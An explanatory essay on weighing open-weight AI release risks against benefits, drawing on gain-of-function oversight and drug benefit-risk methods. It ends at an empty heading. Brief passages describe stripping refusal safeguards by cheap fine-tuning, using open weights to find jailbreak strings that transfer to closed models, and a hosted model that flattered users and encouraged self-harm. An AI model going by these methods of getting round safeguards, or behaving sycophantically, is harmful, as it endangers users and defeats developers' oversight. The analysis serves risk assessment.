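# Weighing the Added Risks of Open-Weight AI Releases Against Their Added Benefits

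## What is being compared when model weights are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. With other models, the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and customers use the model remotely. Releasing the parameters gives an expensive technology to people who could not have built it, some of whom mean harm, and the release cannot be undone. Whether a release does more good than harm depends on the models, tools and information people would have had without it. This is the baseline for the comparison, and choosing a different one can change the answer.

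### What the developer hands over

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with the weights, some fairly standard code and enough hardware can run the model on their own machines, without sending their documents to anyone else. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples to change what it knows or how it behaves. And they can study which internal activity produces an answer.

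They do all this without paying for the original training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But running a large model can still be expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, needs at least eight high-end chips even at reduced numerical precision. Those chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. Small models run on a personal computer, but users of the largest ones often have to rent machines from a cloud company, so not everyone who can download a model for free can run it.

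A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of the model. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, check who its customers are, block accounts and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

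Users can also remove the developer's safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters and account monitoring are not part of the weights, so a user who runs the model at home runs it without them. Refusal training does change the weights, but fine-tuning removes it. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences that independent testers have attacked withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, up to ten times better in one result that Bengio and colleagues cite, but it can also deprive the model of useful knowledge.

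### The options

The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) use the term "open weights" only for models released under an unrestricted licence. They call a model "weights available" if its weights are released under a licence with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use. The distinction matters little for misuse, because a criminal can ignore a licence.

At the other end, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a paid service. Customers send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Structured access gives fewer people deeper access. The developer lets chosen users, such as vetted security researchers, use or study the model under certain conditions, again without publishing the weights.

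Staged release uses such options in sequence, giving access to vetted testers first and the public later. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises withholding the weights until a period of closed or structured access has passed without substantial harm. A developer can also delay release. The argument for delay is that people understand the risks of models behind the frontier better than those of models at the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts this but still argues against holding open models back.

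### The benefits claimed and the misuse feared

Advocates of release often begin with the benefits to research, for which there is some evidence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications that relied on open weights and more than 130 that used closed models, and sorted the ways researchers used the models into eight types. Five are impossible without the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with others. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals mostly need the weights too. Only prompting, which means sending inputs and examining outputs, does not need them, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. CSET chose its open-model papers because they needed weights, so the tally identifies the kinds of work a paid service rules out but does not measure their share of all research.

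The other benefits usually claimed for open weights are harder to measure. Small firms can build products without training a model, which helps competition, although it does nothing about the concentrated market for chips. Hospitals and banks can keep confidential records on their own machines. Security teams can rehearse attacks with the same tools attackers have. Open weights also spread power, because anyone who holds them can change the limits on what the model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model sets those limits alone.

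The feared misuses include help with biological weapons and hacking, as well as phishing, voice-cloning scams, disinformation, sexual images of real people and child abuse material. A less obvious risk is that open weights can help people misuse closed models. *AI Openness* (OECD, 2025) describes how researchers used open weights to find strings of text that make a model comply with forbidden requests, then found that the same strings worked on closed models.

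### The arithmetic of a comparison

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the baseline, and marginal benefit is the good it adds beyond the same baseline. A net assessment sets one against the other to compare the available options. For any option and any alternative to it:

Net value of the option = (benefits under the option − benefits under the alternative) − (harms under the option − harms under the alternative)

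The first bracket is the marginal benefit and the second is the marginal risk. When outcomes are uncertain, each term is an average weighted by probability.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at chemistry and medicine, and that someone can score all its effects in one unit, which is a generous assumption.

| Option | Benefits | Harms | Benefits minus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
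| Paid service | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Open release | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a company could offer its model as a paid service, with 80 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Most users only want answers, which the service gives them. Open release would add 20 units of benefit, from hospitals that cannot send records outside and researchers who need the model's internals, and 30 units of harm, from people who strip the safeguards. If the alternative is no model at all, the net value of open release is (100 − 0) − (40 − 0) = +60, and the company should publish. If the alternative is the paid service, the net value is (100 − 80) − (40 − 10) = −10, and the company should not. The model is the same in both cases, but the second comparison subtracts the 70 units of net value that the service would provide on its own.

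Benefits and harms must be measured against the same alternative. An enthusiast who measures benefits against having no model but harms against the paid service gets 100 − 30 = +70, which is higher than either consistent comparison gives. An opponent who does the reverse gets 20 − 40 = −20.

A release should be compared with what would actually happen without it. A company with servers and customers would probably sell access, but a university laboratory without them might have to shelve the model, so the first sum is the relevant one for the laboratory. A government considering a ban has to ask what developers would do under it. The baseline should also include other developers' open models, and the benefits of a new release may shrink as those models improve. The OECD's *AI Openness* also suggests looking for other ways to get the same benefits, and for ways to reduce the same risks without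 withholding the weights. If the company could give vetted hospitals and laboratories enough access to raise benefits to 95 and harms only to 12, the net benefit would be 83, which is higher than for any option in the table.

Because published weights cannot be recalled, a company may do better to run the service first and learn how much harm publication would cause. Suppose the 40 units of harm are the average of two equally likely cases, 15 and 65. Immediate publication still has a net value of −10 compared with the service. But if the company runs the service until it learns which case it is in, and publishes only in the mild one, it gains 15 half the time and loses nothing otherwise. That averages +7.5, minus whatever is lost by waiting. If the weights could be recalled, the company could publish first and withdraw them if the harm turned out to be severe.

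A year with little reported misuse of a model behind an API is weak evidence about the risks of releasing its weights. The extra harm from open release comes from people who remove safeguards, and API customers have much less scope to do that. Developers can get better evidence by attacking their own model before publication, through fine-tuning and other tampering. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models describe no such test.

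### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

The frame took its present form in February 2024, when *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, for assessing any particular kind of misuse.

For phishing, in which a fraudster writes a personal-looking email to extract a password, the assessor first defines the threat by specifying who would send the emails, with what resources, and how the model would help. In the second and third steps, the assessor describes the situation without open models, in which fraudsters already write such emails and mail filters already catch many of them. The fourth step is to examine the evidence of marginal risk. If filters catch machine-written emails as well as they catch human-written ones, an open model adds little risk. The fifth step is to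 consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models, and the last is to set out the analysis's uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to prove that open models increase the danger. They argued that much of the disagreement came from researchers answering different parts of the question. For example, researchers might show that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is on the internet.

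They also applied the steps themselves, and judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people but low for automated searches for software flaws. The low rating rested on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. That rating now looks less secure. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents had found previously unknown flaws and that criminal and state-linked groups had used AI in real attacks, and they regarded the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. The method still holds up reasonably well, because its last step shows which assumption to check.

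The baseline in the framework can be a restricted release, such as a paid API, instead of the present state of the world. Kapoor and colleagues allow this comparison but warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe. In the invented example, the service let through 10 units of harm. If its safeguards were weaker and it let through 25, open release would be the better choice, with an added benefit of 20 minus an added harm of 15, or +5. The two options break even when the service lets through 20 units, so the decision depends on how well the company polices its own customers, which it can measure.

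About two and a half years after the framework appeared, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that most evaluations still do not systematically test models against existing tools and closed models.

The larger gap is in assessing benefits. Kapoor and colleagues discuss innovation, science, transparency, competition and the spread of decision-making power, with sensible caveats, such as that some research needs the training data as well as the weights. But they give no steps for establishing how much of each benefit a release adds, and they say that their framework cannot trade marginal benefits against marginal risk and leaves out what is lost by not releasing. An assessor who follows it therefore ends up with an estimate of marginal risk but no estimate of marginal benefit to subtract it from. In 2024 NTIA, a US government agency, defined marginal benefits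 and marginal risks against the same comparators, but this falls short of a method for measuring them. Work on benefits, in turn, tends to leave out risks. The OECD's 2026 discussion paper for the G7 covers the benefits of openness and leaves the risks to future research, as Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports.

### When benefits may outweigh risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) comes closest to an official answer. It says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, though this depends on decision-makers' risk tolerance.

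The condition covers models that cannot do much damage, since their marginal risk is small under any baseline and ordinary benefits will exceed it. The report does not conclude for or against releasing more capable models. It recommends that developers evaluate the risks before release, with extra tests for what happens once someone has fine-tuned the model and removed its protections.

The proviso about risk tolerance matters because two people can agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about publication. One will accept a small chance of a very large harm in return for a likely and moderate good, and the other will not. The formula only averages, so it doesn't account for this difference. Some people would express their tolerance as a red line, a limit that forbids release once crossed, whatever the benefits. Others fall back on their priorities. An earlier CSET explainer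 observes that when nobody can quantify the effects, people lean on the benefits or risks of whatever issue they already care about most. Since most risk management in AI remains voluntary, developers usually apply their own risk tolerance when deciding whether to release a model.

Bengio and colleagues also have a reservation about the marginal method itself, which is that small additions to risk can accumulate. If ten releases in a row each add 3 units of harm to a baseline that already includes the previous release, each assessor finds an increase of only 3 units, although the total increase is 30. The OECD compares this to the frog in slowly heating water. One precaution is to measure the added risk twice, against the world as it stands and against the world at a fixed earlier date.

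## Gain-of-function research: a government-commissioned risk and benefit assessment

Few assessments of AI models estimate both the risks and the benefits that a release adds. Between 2014 and 2016, the US government paid for a study that tried to estimate both for a small class of virus experiments. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is routine genetics. The study covered experiments that might make a virus spread more easily between people or cause worse disease. Scientists run these experiments to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic and to help prepare vaccines and drugs.

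### The pause

The controversy began when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis commissioned by the government, recounts what followed. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, first recommended that the teams publish their findings without the detailed methods. It later approved full publication of revised papers, which appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. In 2014, government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1.

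On 17 October 2014, the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, though tests on natural strains could continue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, then hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The firm's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists four subjects it had to assess: accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

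### Two estimates of the same accident

Before Gryphon started, scientists were already disputing how likely an accident was. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a sample calculation. US laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Models of influenza gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

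They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million, and only the larger figure is consistent with the low-end expected toll of 2,000.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, Fouchier recalculated the risk for his own laboratory in Rotterdam, where one of the two ferret experiments had taken place. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he started from fewer than one infection in 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by 10 for the laboratory's extra containment and training. He then subtracted 65% for vaccination and 80% of the remainder for prompt antiviral treatment. For the ten people working there, he expected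 less than one infection in a million years.

Fouchier then lowered the estimated chance that an infection would spread, which was originally 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because of quarantine, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well in people.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
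| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, the product of a 2,000-fold difference in the chance of infection and a 20,000-fold difference in the chance of spread. Four round numbers in Fouchier's calculation (10, 100, 100 and 2) together account for a factor of 200,000. The remaining factor of 200 comes from his reading of the accident records and from published results on vaccines and drugs.

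In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary and objected to both factors of 100. Clinical evidence suggested that vaccination and treatment would make a worker at most five to eight times less infectious. The historical infection rate also came partly from workers who already had vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier had counted some of the protection twice. Under a standard statistical rule, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% a year, which is not much lower than the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had started with.

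Their most damaging objection was that all of Fouchier's safeguards can fail together. In the three accidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently reported, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. Quarantine and vaccination at the first laboratory don't protect workers at the laboratory that receives the material. If only one infection in a hundred happens this way, even perfect safeguards at the first laboratory can't reduce the overall chance of spread by more than a factor of 100, whereas Fouchier had calculated a reduction by a factor of 20,000.

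This makes one accident in 33 billion years hard to believe, but it does not show that the higher estimate is right for Fouchier's laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby had applied an average from many kinds of laboratory to a few specialised ones, and they acknowledged that better containment or a milder virus could make the true figure lower. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Fouchier did this research for a living and his critics had already called for a halt. An average weighted by probability is of little use when estimates of the probability are this far apart, so some people turn to decision rules that don't use probabilities.

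The reply also connected the risks to the benefits. Fouchier had argued that a virus adapted to ferrets might be mild in people. If that were true of three altered strains in four, an assessor should cut the estimated risk by three-quarters, but health authorities would also be responding to a strain that is mild in people in three out of four warnings based on the experiments. Fouchier thought the work would still teach scientists how viruses spread through the air. But an assumption used to lower the estimated risk should also be applied to the estimated benefits. Similarly, a developer who says that an open model has too little knowledge of biology to help an attacker cannot also expect it to contribute much to vaccine research.

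### How Gryphon modelled accidents

Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it spreads around the world. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015) uses a different model for each. For the first, Gryphon drew fault trees, which are diagrams of how equipment failures and human errors combine, and ran them many times with randomly varied inputs. For the second, it used a model in which each patient infects a random number of others, because many outbreaks die out by chance after a few cases. For the third, it took an influenza planning model that US health agencies already used and ran it on several regions of the world.

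The main gap in the data was human error. Most laboratory accidents start with a mistake, but Gryphon found very little information on how often laboratory staff make them and had to borrow figures from other industries. In February 2016 Casagrande, who led the study, said that this had prevented a rigorous estimate of absolute risk. Gryphon instead compared an accident involving a modified strain with the same accident involving a natural one:

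Relative risk = (accident rate × chance of escape × deaths, for the modified strain) ÷ (accident rate × chance of escape × deaths, for the natural strain)

If the modification does not affect the accident rate, the unknown rate cancels out. In one of Casagrande's examples, a modified seasonal flu strain is two to three times as likely to escape local control and could kill ten times as many people, so the risk is 20 to 30 times as high.

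The NSABB working group pointed out in *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that a risk ratio depends on the baseline risk. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk may matter less than a small increase in a large one. Gryphon first compared modified pandemic strains with the 1918 influenza virus, which was so dangerous that no modification seemed to add much. The same experiments would have looked riskier if Gryphon had compared the modified strains with a milder natural one. Gryphon later added a comparison with the 1957 pandemic strain, because exposure to the 2009 virus had given many people some protection against the 1918 virus. The working group also warned that a twofold difference could fall within the study's margin of error.

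Choosing a natural strain for comparison is like choosing a baseline for an AI release. A new open model may add little risk compared with the most dangerous model already available, but a great deal compared with a typical one. Casagrande thought much of the argument over gain-of-function research came from disagreement about how much risk was acceptable. He said relative figures could show whether an experiment needed more safety measures, but not whether it was worth doing.

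The study still produced some absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, cites Gryphon for a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. Forty laboratories as safe as Fouchier believed his to be would together produce a risk more than 10,000 times lower than the bottom of that range. But the top of the range is 50 times the bottom, and the working group cautioned against inferring absolute risks from Gryphon's relative ones.

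### Deliberate misuse

Gryphon had even less data on malicious acts. It reviewed past incidents, interviewed security and law enforcement specialists, and identified which people could plausibly carry out which acts. Insiders were the main concern, since an outsider acting alone had little chance of getting past working security. To estimate the harm, Gryphon assumed that an attacker had already infected one or ten people. The working group noted that nobody could say how likely that was.

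Gryphon therefore calculated how often malicious acts would have to occur to pose as much risk as accidents, which amounts to a break-even analysis. Casagrande (2016) reported that the two risks would be equal if a malicious act secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years. He thought thefts and similar incidents had happened often enough in the past that security deserved as much attention as safety, though readers who disagree can still use the threshold.

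Gryphon assessed the misuse of information separately. It counted a result as adding risk only if someone could use it to cause harm and no published method already achieved the same thing. Casagrande found little remaining information risk for influenza, because the relevant methods were already published, and more for coronaviruses.

This is a very pure form of the marginal approach, so small additions of risk can again accumulate unnoticed. The test can also miss differences in skill. Gryphon noted that some published methods required training in molecular biology, so an AI model that guided an untrained person through public information could add risk without revealing any new facts.

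### Benefits and their alternatives

NSABB had asked for the probability of each benefit, but Gryphon described the obstacles to each one instead. The benefits of an experiment depend on what other people later do with the results, such as developing a vaccine and getting it licensed, and there was little established method for predicting that. The working group would have liked numbers, but accepted that a description of the obstacles might be the best anyone could do.

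The analysts started from gaps in public health, such as the wait of at least six months for vaccines against a new pandemic strain. They listed everything that might close that gap. Gain-of-function research could help produce vaccine viruses that grow faster, but the list also included ingredients that stretch each dose, quicker manufacturing methods, and a universal flu vaccine. For each, they asked whether gain-of-function research offered something unique, or at least faster or more effective. They also reviewed the published arguments on both sides and contacted the people who had made them.

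Gryphon's answers varied with the purpose of the research, which contradicts broad claims that the research was indispensable or useless. For coronaviruses, Gryphon judged some of it critical for developing animal models and testing new drugs. Gryphon also found that it offered unique benefits for studying how these viruses cross between species, but that other methods could contribute too.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed a stricter comparison. They wanted to compare the whole programme with and without the experiments, because money spent on them could not be spent on other influenza research, surveillance or vaccine development. An unforeseen discovery would not count in favour of the risky work, since the research that replaced it might produce one too. Competition for funds matters less for model weights, because the developer has already paid for training when it decides whether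 to publish them, and withholding them frees little money. Gryphon's comparison transfers better. For each benefit of publishing weights, the alternative would be a paid service or structured access.

The working group complained that Gryphon's study did not put risks and benefits in comparable terms, which made it hard to tell whether the benefits justified the risks, and that it examined the risks of the alternatives less thoroughly than their benefits. Ten years later, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed publications and interviewed eight experts for its report *High Risk Research* (2026). The report found that gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but that there was still no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

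### From case-by-case review to a ban

The NSABB working group took its recommendations to the full board in May 2016. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed more oversight: work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It recommended that people from several disciplines give such proposals an extra review before funding, and said that some should not go ahead. The group also wanted the government to find ways to oversee this work regardless of who funded it.

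In 2017 the White House issued guidance for federal departments on reviewing proposals for gain-of-function research before funding them, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework. The department's reviewers consider the risks, the benefits and the researchers' capacity to work safely. The Government Accountability Office has criticised the secrecy of the process. In 2023 it asked the department to standardise its terms and publish more about how it applies its criteria, but by December 2025 the department had done neither.

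A 2024 policy made researchers and their institutions do more of the risk and benefit assessment. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy*, a critical account, explains that the lead scientist had to write an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks, which a committee at the scientist's own institution then approved. Lipsitch and Inglesby had argued in 2014 that people with a personal stake in the outcome should not direct such assessments. AI developers that assess their own models before release have the same conflict of interest.

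In May 2025 an executive order called for a stricter policy, and in June NIH suspended funding for projects the order covered. The deadlines passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The White House approved one on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and published it eight days later. It bars federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The definition includes seven outcomes, among them greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy is based on an experiment's possible consequences, while earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens.

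For the research it covers, the policy replaces case-by-case weighing of risks and benefits with something close to a red line. Critics object that this ignores what the country loses by stopping the research. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that the policy could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. Whether the ban is reasonable despite these objections depends partly on risk tolerance. Gryphon's study could not settle this because it lacked a probability for the benefits and an agreed limit for the risks.

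The policy barely addresses AI. It sets up a group of federal agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology, but Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it does not call for banning AI in hazardous projects.

### How far the precedent applies to model weights

A published method, like a published model, cannot be taken back. NSABB at first wanted to withhold the methods in the ferret papers, which led to a dispute over partial release. But a funder can reject an experiment before the dangerous information exists, whereas a developer considering whether to publish weights already has the model on its servers, and often customers are already using it. Refusing release therefore prevents only the additional harm from open access.

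The research also involved few people. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a 2026 paper, counts 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were modifying dangerous bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals. Casagrande and colleagues estimated that about 40 US groups had the ability and similar enough interests to do gain-of-function work, with median government funding of $1.5 million a year. Inspectors can visit that many laboratories and analysts can count accidents per laboratory-year, but nobody can do the same for the unknown users of an open-weight model. Harm from those users would come mostly from deliberate misuse, for which Gryphon could offer a threshold but no probability.

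The US government could stop much gain-of-function research by withholding the public grants that funded it. Companies in several countries train open-weight models with their own money, so a government that wants to prevent a release needs a law that binds the developer.

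## Drug approval: how regulators weigh unlike benefits and harms

Gryphon left the US government with risks and benefits in different units and no agreed way to combine them. Drug regulators have the same problem with many new medicines. A drug may spare thousands of patients pain but kill a few others, and regulators must decide whether to approve it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly weighs such benefits and harms in words, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has experimented with weighing them numerically.

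### The FDA's framework

US law allows the FDA to approve a drug only if it is safe and effective for the use on its label. Since every drug can do harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how reviewers judge this. They fill in a table with four rows: the condition and its severity, the other available treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with ways to manage them. For each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in another. They then write an overall judgment.

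The row on current treatments serves as a baseline. The FDA will accept a more serious risk if patients have no other treatment, or if the drug helps people whom existing drugs have failed. It accepts less risk if safer treatments exist, or if healthy people will take the drug to prevent a disease. It treats uncertainty in much the same way, and may accept smaller trials for a serious rare disease. A side effect can therefore rule out one drug but not another, even if it is equally common with both.

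This is looser than subtracting the old treatment's benefits and harms from the new one's. Many trials compare a drug only with a placebo, so reviewers have to judge for themselves how it compares with existing drugs. The FDA suggests including an approved treatment in the trial when that comparison could be critical.

The FDA judges a drug's benefits and harms across all the patients it is intended for. It may refuse a drug that some of them would gladly take, if the drug would do more harm than good overall and nobody can tell in advance who would benefit. If doctors can identify those patients, the FDA can approve the drug for them alone. For opioid painkillers and other controlled substances, it also considers misuse and accidental exposure among people who are not patients.

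The FDA describes the last step as a subjective judgment. Companies can submit calculations that combine benefits and risks, but these only inform the decision. This lets reviewers consider things that are hard to quantify, but the finished table doesn't show how much of a given harm they would have accepted for a given benefit. Two reviewers could agree on all four rows and still reach opposite conclusions, with no way to measure how much their judgments differ.

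### Swing weighting in Europe

The EMA tried a method that does measure the gap, multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several criteria and combines the scores using weights. Between October 2010 and February 2011, a team visited national regulators in France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. At each one, four to six people who knew a drug under review built a numerical model of it in a day. The drugs were confidential, so the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) illustrates the method with Drug X, a hypothetical arthritis treatment.

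The assessors first choose the effects that could change the decision. Drug X has four favourable effects and five unfavourable ones, including tuberculosis and death. For each effect, they set a worst and a best value and convert the data into a score from 0 to 100. The score need not change in proportion to the data. For cancer, Drug X scores 100 if no patients develop it, 50 if 0.5% do and 20 if 1% do, so the first few cases lower the score the most.

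Assessors have to convert points on the cancer scale and the joint-damage scale to a common unit before they can compare them. The EMA compares this to temperature, where a change of five degrees Celsius equals a change of nine degrees Fahrenheit. Assessors make the conversion by swing weighting. A facilitator asks them how large the difference, or swing, is from worst to best on each scale, and how much they care about it compared with the swings on other scales. They give the swing that matters most a weight of 100 and the others a share of that.

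For Drug X, the assessors had to compare reducing deaths from 3% of patients to none with raising the share of patients who reach a 70% improvement in their arthritis from none to all. With difficulty, they eventually judged the two changes about equal. If both scales are linear, one death then offsets 33 patients with that improvement. The figure falls to about 16 when the model also counts those patients as reaching the 20% and 50% targets, which have their own weights. Anyone who approves a drug that kills some patients has accepted a trade-off of this kind, though a regulator might hesitate to publish the number.

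The favourable effects received 57% of the total weight and the unfavourable ones 43%. The lower dose scored 55, the higher dose 50 and the placebo 44. When the assessors varied the weights, the placebo came first only once the weight on unfavourable effects rose to about 74%, so people could disagree a good deal about how much the harms matter and still choose the same dose. The ranking was more sensitive to the joint-damage data. Moving those results one standard deviation against the drug and in favour of the placebo put the placebo first. This test was harsh because it used the spread among individual patients, which is much wider than the uncertainty about the average.

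Swing weights are easy to confuse with ratings of general importance, but they also depend on how much the options differ. Death matters more than stiff joints, but if two drugs differ by one death in a million patients, deaths should hardly affect the choice between them. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a literature review, describes a study in which 25 Russian health officials ranked criteria differently when they used swing weights than when they rated general importance. Rare but serious events can still be hard to weight, as IMI PROTECT, a European research project on drug safety, found.

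EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) recommends full models mainly for difficult or contentious cases. For other drugs, a table of effects with their uncertainties may be enough. Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*, report that the FDA first used the method for ticagrelor, a drug that prevents heart attacks but can cause dangerous bleeding. They also describe a model that a vaccine's manufacturer submitted to the EMA, in which vaccination scored 66 and no vaccination 46. The manufacturer stands to gain from such a result, but a regulator can at least see how the model weights benefits and harms, and change those weights.

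Chisholm and colleagues want more regulators to adopt the method, but there is little evidence that it leads to better decisions. In the EMA's tests, 19 participants filled in questionnaires before and after the workshops, and on average they preferred the modelling to their usual process. The tests could not show whether the models would have improved the outcome, because they ran alongside the real reviews without affecting them.

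### An example for a model release

Suppose a developer can offer its model as a paid service, give vetted institutions structured access, or publish the weights. The developer cares about three effects: research projects that need the model's internals, hospitals that can use the model on confidential records, and large frauds committed with the model's help. It estimates what each option would add per year compared with a world without the model, then converts the estimates into scores.

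| | Research projects (worst 0, best 200) | Hospitals (worst 0, best 500) | Large frauds (worst 40, best 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | 20, scores 10 | 50, scores 10 | 4, scores 90 |
| Structured access | 120, scores 60 | 200, scores 40 | 8, scores 80 |
| Open release | 200, scores 100 | 500, scores 100 | 40, scores 0 |
| Swing weight | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| Share of total weight | 36% | 24% | 40% |

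The developer decides that going from 40 frauds to none matters most, and gives that swing 100. Going from no research projects to 200 matters nine-tenths as much, and going from no hospitals to 500 matters six-tenths as much. Dividing each weight by their sum, 250, gives the shares in the last row. The total for each option is then:

Total = (research weight × research score) + (hospital weight × hospital score) + (fraud weight × fraud score)

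Structured access scores 0.36 × 60 + 0.24 × 40 + 0.40 × 80 = 63.2, compared with 60 for open release and 42 for the paid service.

The developer now varies the weight on fraud and keeps the other two in the same proportion to each other.

| Weight on fraud | Paid service | Structured access | Open release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 | 60.4 | 70 | Open release |
| 40% | 42 | 63.2 | 60 | Structured access |
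| 85% | 78 | 75.8 | 15 | Paid service |

Open release and structured access tie when fraud has 37.5% of the weight, which corresponds to a swing weight of 90 instead of 100. Open release therefore wins for anyone who cares slightly less about the frauds than about the research. The paid service comes first only when fraud has more than about 81% of the weight. The EMA's charts would give fraud a red bar, which marks a criterion whose weight needs to move by less than five percentage points to change the winner. The estimates matter as much as the weights, since open release would also win if it led to 36 frauds instead of 40.

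The method doesn't determine how much weight the developer should give each benefit and harm. According to the EMA, decision theory requires only that the weights be the decision-maker's own, and a drug company, a regulator, a doctor and a patient may each choose different ones. A fraud victim would probably choose different weights from the developer's. In the sum, enough research can offset any number of frauds, so a developer with a red line has to apply it separately. The method also assumes that people can set a rate of exchange between any two values, which not everyone accepts.

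### Natalizumab

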